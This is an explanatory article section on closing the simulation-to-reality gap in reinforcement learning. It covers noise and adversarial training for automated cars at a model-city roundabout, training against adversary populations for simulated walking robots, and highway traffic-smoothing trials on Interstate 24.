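Roboticists now generally use noise to supplement an accurate simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, advises engineers to reduce the differences between simulation and reality where they can and train the policy to tolerate the rest. It then recommends testing the policy on the real system, using the results to correct the simulator, and training again. It also recommends measuring delay and control frequency as well as physical properties such as mass.

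Aljalbout and colleagues are also wary of simple Gaussian noise, the kind used at the roundabout. Errors in real sensors often persist from one reading to the next and depend on what the robot is doing. A blocked camera, for example, can lose a car for several readings in a row. A policy trained only with independent errors may fail when this happens.

Measuring a system can improve a policy much more than adding randomness to its training, at least in simple cases. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a simulated pendulum whose mass and length they had hidden from the training program. Scores were negative, and scores closer to zero were better. Without measurements, the average score was −771. Training across a wide range of masses and lengths that included the true ones raised it only to −749, because a policy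 that has to handle every pendulum is mediocre on each. Ten short measurement runs raised it to −344.

The experiment used no physical robot, and its training program already had the correct equations, with only two unknown numbers. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomness to be more useful when a simulator omits an effect such as friction or delay, as SUMO did for the robotic cars. But the city's precise cameras also make a delay easy to measure. Jang and colleagues could have commanded a change in speed, timed the response and added the delay to the simulator.

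Aljalbout and colleagues describe a further check that needs no new driving. Engineers replay the commands from a real run in the simulator and compare the simulated path with the recorded one:

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the cars at step $t$, such as their positions and speeds, and $T$ is the number of steps. A large value of $\mathcal{E}$ means the simulated cars respond differently from the real ones. Applying this check to the failed noise-free runs could have helped show whether the collisions came from the cars' response or from faulty inputs, such as a miscounted queue.

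A successful run shows only that a policy works under that run's conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments. Aljalbout and colleagues add that success rates are most informative when starting conditions vary from trial to trial, but the roundabout trials all began from the same conditions.

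## Later tests: random arrivals, adversarial noise and full-size cars

Chalaki and six colleagues, who had also run the first roundabout experiment, repeated it in less predictable traffic. They reported the results in 2019 and revised their paper in 2020. This time they varied the number of cars and their arrival times, and tested seven policies instead of two. They ran 191 trials with learned policies, up from six in the first experiment, and 47 with the baseline, up from one.

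Some of the results contradict those of the first experiment. A policy trained without noise drove safely, while the one trained with random noise on both observations and actions did worst.

### A less predictable roundabout

For each trial, the researchers chose the size of each group at random, from two to five cars in the north and two to eight in the west. The two automated leaders therefore made up 15% to 50% of the traffic. The researchers also delayed the release of each group by a random time, up to one second in the west and four in the north. In four seconds, a car at the baseline's average speed of 0.23 m/s covers about 0.9 m, or seven times the length of its chassis. A policy that had learned to slow down for only one arrangement of cars would often have done so at the wrong time.

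Training was also more varied. The program drew new group sizes at the start of every rollout, and the network received them as two extra inputs. The researchers changed several other settings too:

| Setting | First experiment | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Trust Region Policy Optimization | Proximal Policy Optimization |
| Speed limit in simulation | 15 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Hardest braking by a leader | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
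| Random noise on accelerations (standard deviation) | 0.1 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Random noise on leaders' positions (share of full scale) | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The new reward doubled the weight of the speed term and kept the penalties for stationary and very slow cars. It added penalties for speeding and for jerky driving, which the program measured as the variance of the last ten accelerations.

### Training against an adversary

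One of the seven policies had no added noise. Three had random Gaussian noise added to the observations, the accelerations or both. The other three faced an adversary, a second neural network that likewise disturbed the observations, the accelerations or both. The first experiment had left open whether an adversary would work better than random noise.

At each step, the adversary produces 22 numbers between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by 0.1. The program then adds two of them to the leaders' accelerations and the other 20 to selected observations, which are the positions and speeds of the two leaders and the distances of other cars from the merge points. Some versions disturb only the accelerations or only the observations.

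The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, so training solves

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the driving policy and $\phi$ for those of the adversary. As the policy learns to cope with one pattern of disturbance, the adversary learns another that hurts it more.

An adversary can concentrate its errors in the seconds before the merge, when a mistake does the most harm, whereas random noise is spread evenly over the journey. It can also push in the same direction throughout, as friction or a worn gearbox would. Over 20 seconds without correction, a constant push of 0.1 m/s² moves a car about 20 m from its intended position, while random errors of 0.5 m/s² typically move it about 25 m. The adversary can therefore move a car almost as far with a fifth of the force, and without making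 it lurch every second.

### Results in the model city

All seven policies metered traffic in the model city. The table gives the average over all trials in each case. A positive figure for time saved means a shorter journey than in the baseline.

| Training | Average time (s) | Average speed (m/s) | Trials | Time saved | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no learned policy) | 23.6 | 0.23 | 47 | – | 0 |
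| No noise | 22.8 | 0.23 | 32 | +3.5% | 0 |
| Random noise on observations | 23.0 | 0.23 | 18 | +2.6% | 0 |
| Random noise on actions | 23.1 | 0.22 | 37 | +2.4% | 0 |
| Random noise on both | 25.8 | 0.21 | 26 | −9.2% | 0 |
| Adversary on observations | 21.4 | 0.24 | 26 | +9.6% | 10 |
| Adversary on actions | 22.1 | 0.23 | 23 | +6.4% | 0 |
| Adversary on both | 22.1 | 0.24 | 29 | +6.3% | 0 |

The policy with an adversary only on its observations saved the most time, but it was also the only one that crashed. It accelerated especially fast, and the two leaders collided in ten of 26 trials, which makes the policy unusable. Chalaki and colleagues don't say whether its average time includes those trials.

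The other two adversarial policies saved more than 6% without a crash. Adversarial training usually left only one car waiting at the northern entrance, so the northern group saved time and the western group lost little. When there were few cars, the two groups sometimes took turns merging.

### The reversal

In the first experiment, the noise-free policy caused pile-ups, while the policy trained with noise on both observations and actions succeeded. In the retest, the noise-free policy completed all 32 trials safely and saved slightly more time than any policy trained with random noise. This doesn't prove that the policy is safe, since one with a true crash rate of up to about 9% could plausibly complete 32 trials without a crash, but the first noise-free policy crashed repeatedly.

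Chalaki and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but several of their changes could have made noise unnecessary. Random group sizes are already a form of domain randomization. The jerk penalty favours smooth commands, which a motor can follow more accurately. The new limits let a simulated leader stop from top speed in under three seconds instead of 15, so it has more chance to correct a late decision.

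The poor result with random noise on both observations and actions may come from the size of the action noise. An error of 0.5 m/s² is half the greatest acceleration a leader can command. When a leader can't control its arrival time precisely, the safest plan is to leave a large gap behind the other group. Noise on the observations makes control harder still by hiding how far the leader has drifted from its plan. This would explain why Chalaki and colleagues saw this policy meter traffic so heavily that travel time increased. It would also fit the first experiment's conclusion that small amounts of noise are enough, since the action noise there was a fifth as large.

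The retest changed the learning algorithm, the reward, the vehicle limits and the noise all at once, so its results can't show which change stopped the noise-free policy from failing. As in the first experiment, the researchers trained only one network for each case, so any result may be due to chance in a single training run.

The comparison between random and adversarial noise has a similar problem, because the two kinds of noise were not matched in size. The adversary could change an acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², while the random errors were typically five times larger. For leaders' positions, the adversary's limit was 0.1 and the typical random error was only 0.02.

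### How large are the differences?

Chalaki and colleagues give no error bars, but their data allow a rough estimate. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of average travel time from trial to trial. The standard error of the difference between two cases with $n_1$ and $n_2$ trials is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

A difference smaller than about twice this value could easily be due to chance. The average time was between 15 and 20 seconds in about 15% of the baseline trials and 30% of the trials with the adversary on both. This suggests that $s$ is roughly 4 seconds, which is plausible when one trial has four cars and another has 13.

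| Comparison | Difference (s) | Twice the standard error (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on both, against no noise | 3.0 slower | 2.1 |
| Adversary on both, against random noise on both | 3.7 faster | 2.2 |
| Adversary on both, against baseline | 1.5 faster | 1.9 |
| Adversary on both, against no noise | 0.7 faster | 2.1 |

On this estimate, the harm from random noise on both is fairly clear, and so is the advantage of adversarial noise over it. The 6% saving against the baseline is less certain, and the trials can't distinguish the adversarial policy from the noise-free one. The researchers could have made the comparison more precise by testing every policy on the same list of group sizes and delays, so that none faced larger groups by chance.

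Metering also seems to have made journeys more consistent, as it may have done in the first experiment. About 8% of baseline trials had an average speed between 0.10 and 0.15 m/s, while others reached 0.35 to 0.40 m/s. With the adversary on both, about 65% of trials averaged between 0.20 and 0.25 m/s, compared with 55% in the baseline.

### One adversary or several

Members of the Berkeley group soon found a weakness in adversarial training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, including Jang and Bayen, argue that a policy can learn to counter one adversary without becoming robust in general (2020).

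Their example is a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. When training ends and the wind stops, it still leans and may fall over. Making the adversary's choices random at every step doesn't help, because gusts from opposite directions cancel on average. The robot needs to be trained for a strong wind that lasts the whole walk but could come from either side, and a single adversary of the usual kind can't represent that.

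The same thing could have happened at the roundabout. If the adversary always made approaching cars look closer than they were, the policy would learn to treat them as farther away than they looked. In the model city, with no adversary, it would drive into gaps that were too small. This would fit the ten crashes, but neither paper tests the explanation.

Vinitsky and colleagues propose training against a population of adversaries. Each rollout uses one randomly chosen adversary throughout. The program updates the policy after every batch, but updates each adversary only from its own rollouts. If the policy overcompensates for one disturbance, an adversary that has learned the opposite one can then easily exploit it.

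They first checked whether policies had adapted too closely to their own adversaries. They repeated the training with different random numbers, then swapped the adversaries between runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries did well against their own and those from other runs.

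They then tested transfer on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. In the tests, they set the friction of individual body parts very high or very low, in combinations that had not appeared in training. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs per method. For domain randomization, they varied overall friction and body mass during training.

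| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries did better than one on every robot, although the gain on the Ant was only 2%. In a second test, which changed friction and body mass together, training with one adversary lowered the Hopper's reward by 7% compared with ordinary training, while training with three raised it by 73%. The Hopper's performance peaked at three adversaries and tended to decline as more were added, perhaps because each adversary had fewer rollouts to learn from.

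Domain randomization did best on the Hopper and the Ant but worst on the Half-Cheetah, where the policy specialized in low-friction conditions and did badly in the rest. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the range of friction upwards, domain randomization became the most robust method on the Half-Cheetah too. Its success depended on choosing a suitable range, which adversarial training doesn't require. All these tests were in simulation, so they don't show that training against a population of adversaries would help a policy transfer to hardware.

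### Full-size cars on Interstate 24

Bayen's group next worked with partners on full-size cars, aiming to save fuel by smoothing stop-and-go waves on a highway. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) call the model city a "toy network" in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*.

For the highway, the researchers replaced SUMO with a simpler simulator based on 772 km of driving they recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville (Vinitsky, 2022, *From sim-to-real*). In training, the RL car followed a simulated car that replayed one of these journeys, and five cars using the Intelligent Driver Model followed the RL car. The policy cut simulated fuel use by 16% for the RL car and 10% for the platoon.

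Four cars used this policy on the highway in August 2021, in three runs on one morning. The researchers had to add rules for situations missing from training. For example, the policy slowed down instead of catching up when the car ahead was more than 150 m away. A separate safety controller could also override the policy. The reported 8% fuel saving for the RL cars came from replaying the journeys in simulation, not from measuring fuel.

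The MegaVanderTest of November 2022 used 100 cars. Its policy set the speed and gap on each car's adaptive cruise control, which kept its standard safety functions. Additional software limited the speed setting to between 20 and 73 mph. In a simulation of congested traffic with 4% automated cars, the policy improved fuel economy by about 9%.

The field results are harder to interpret because no one knows how traffic would have moved that week without the RL cars. Jang and colleagues instead used data from three mornings to compare vehicles at different distances behind the RL cars. Those close behind had steadier speeds and lower estimated fuel use per second, but they also drove more slowly, which can reduce fuel use per second without reducing fuel use per mile.

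*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley blog post, gives a field estimate of 15–20% energy savings around the controlled cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses camera data from the same highway in the summer of 2024, so it doesn't measure the effect of the 100 cars.
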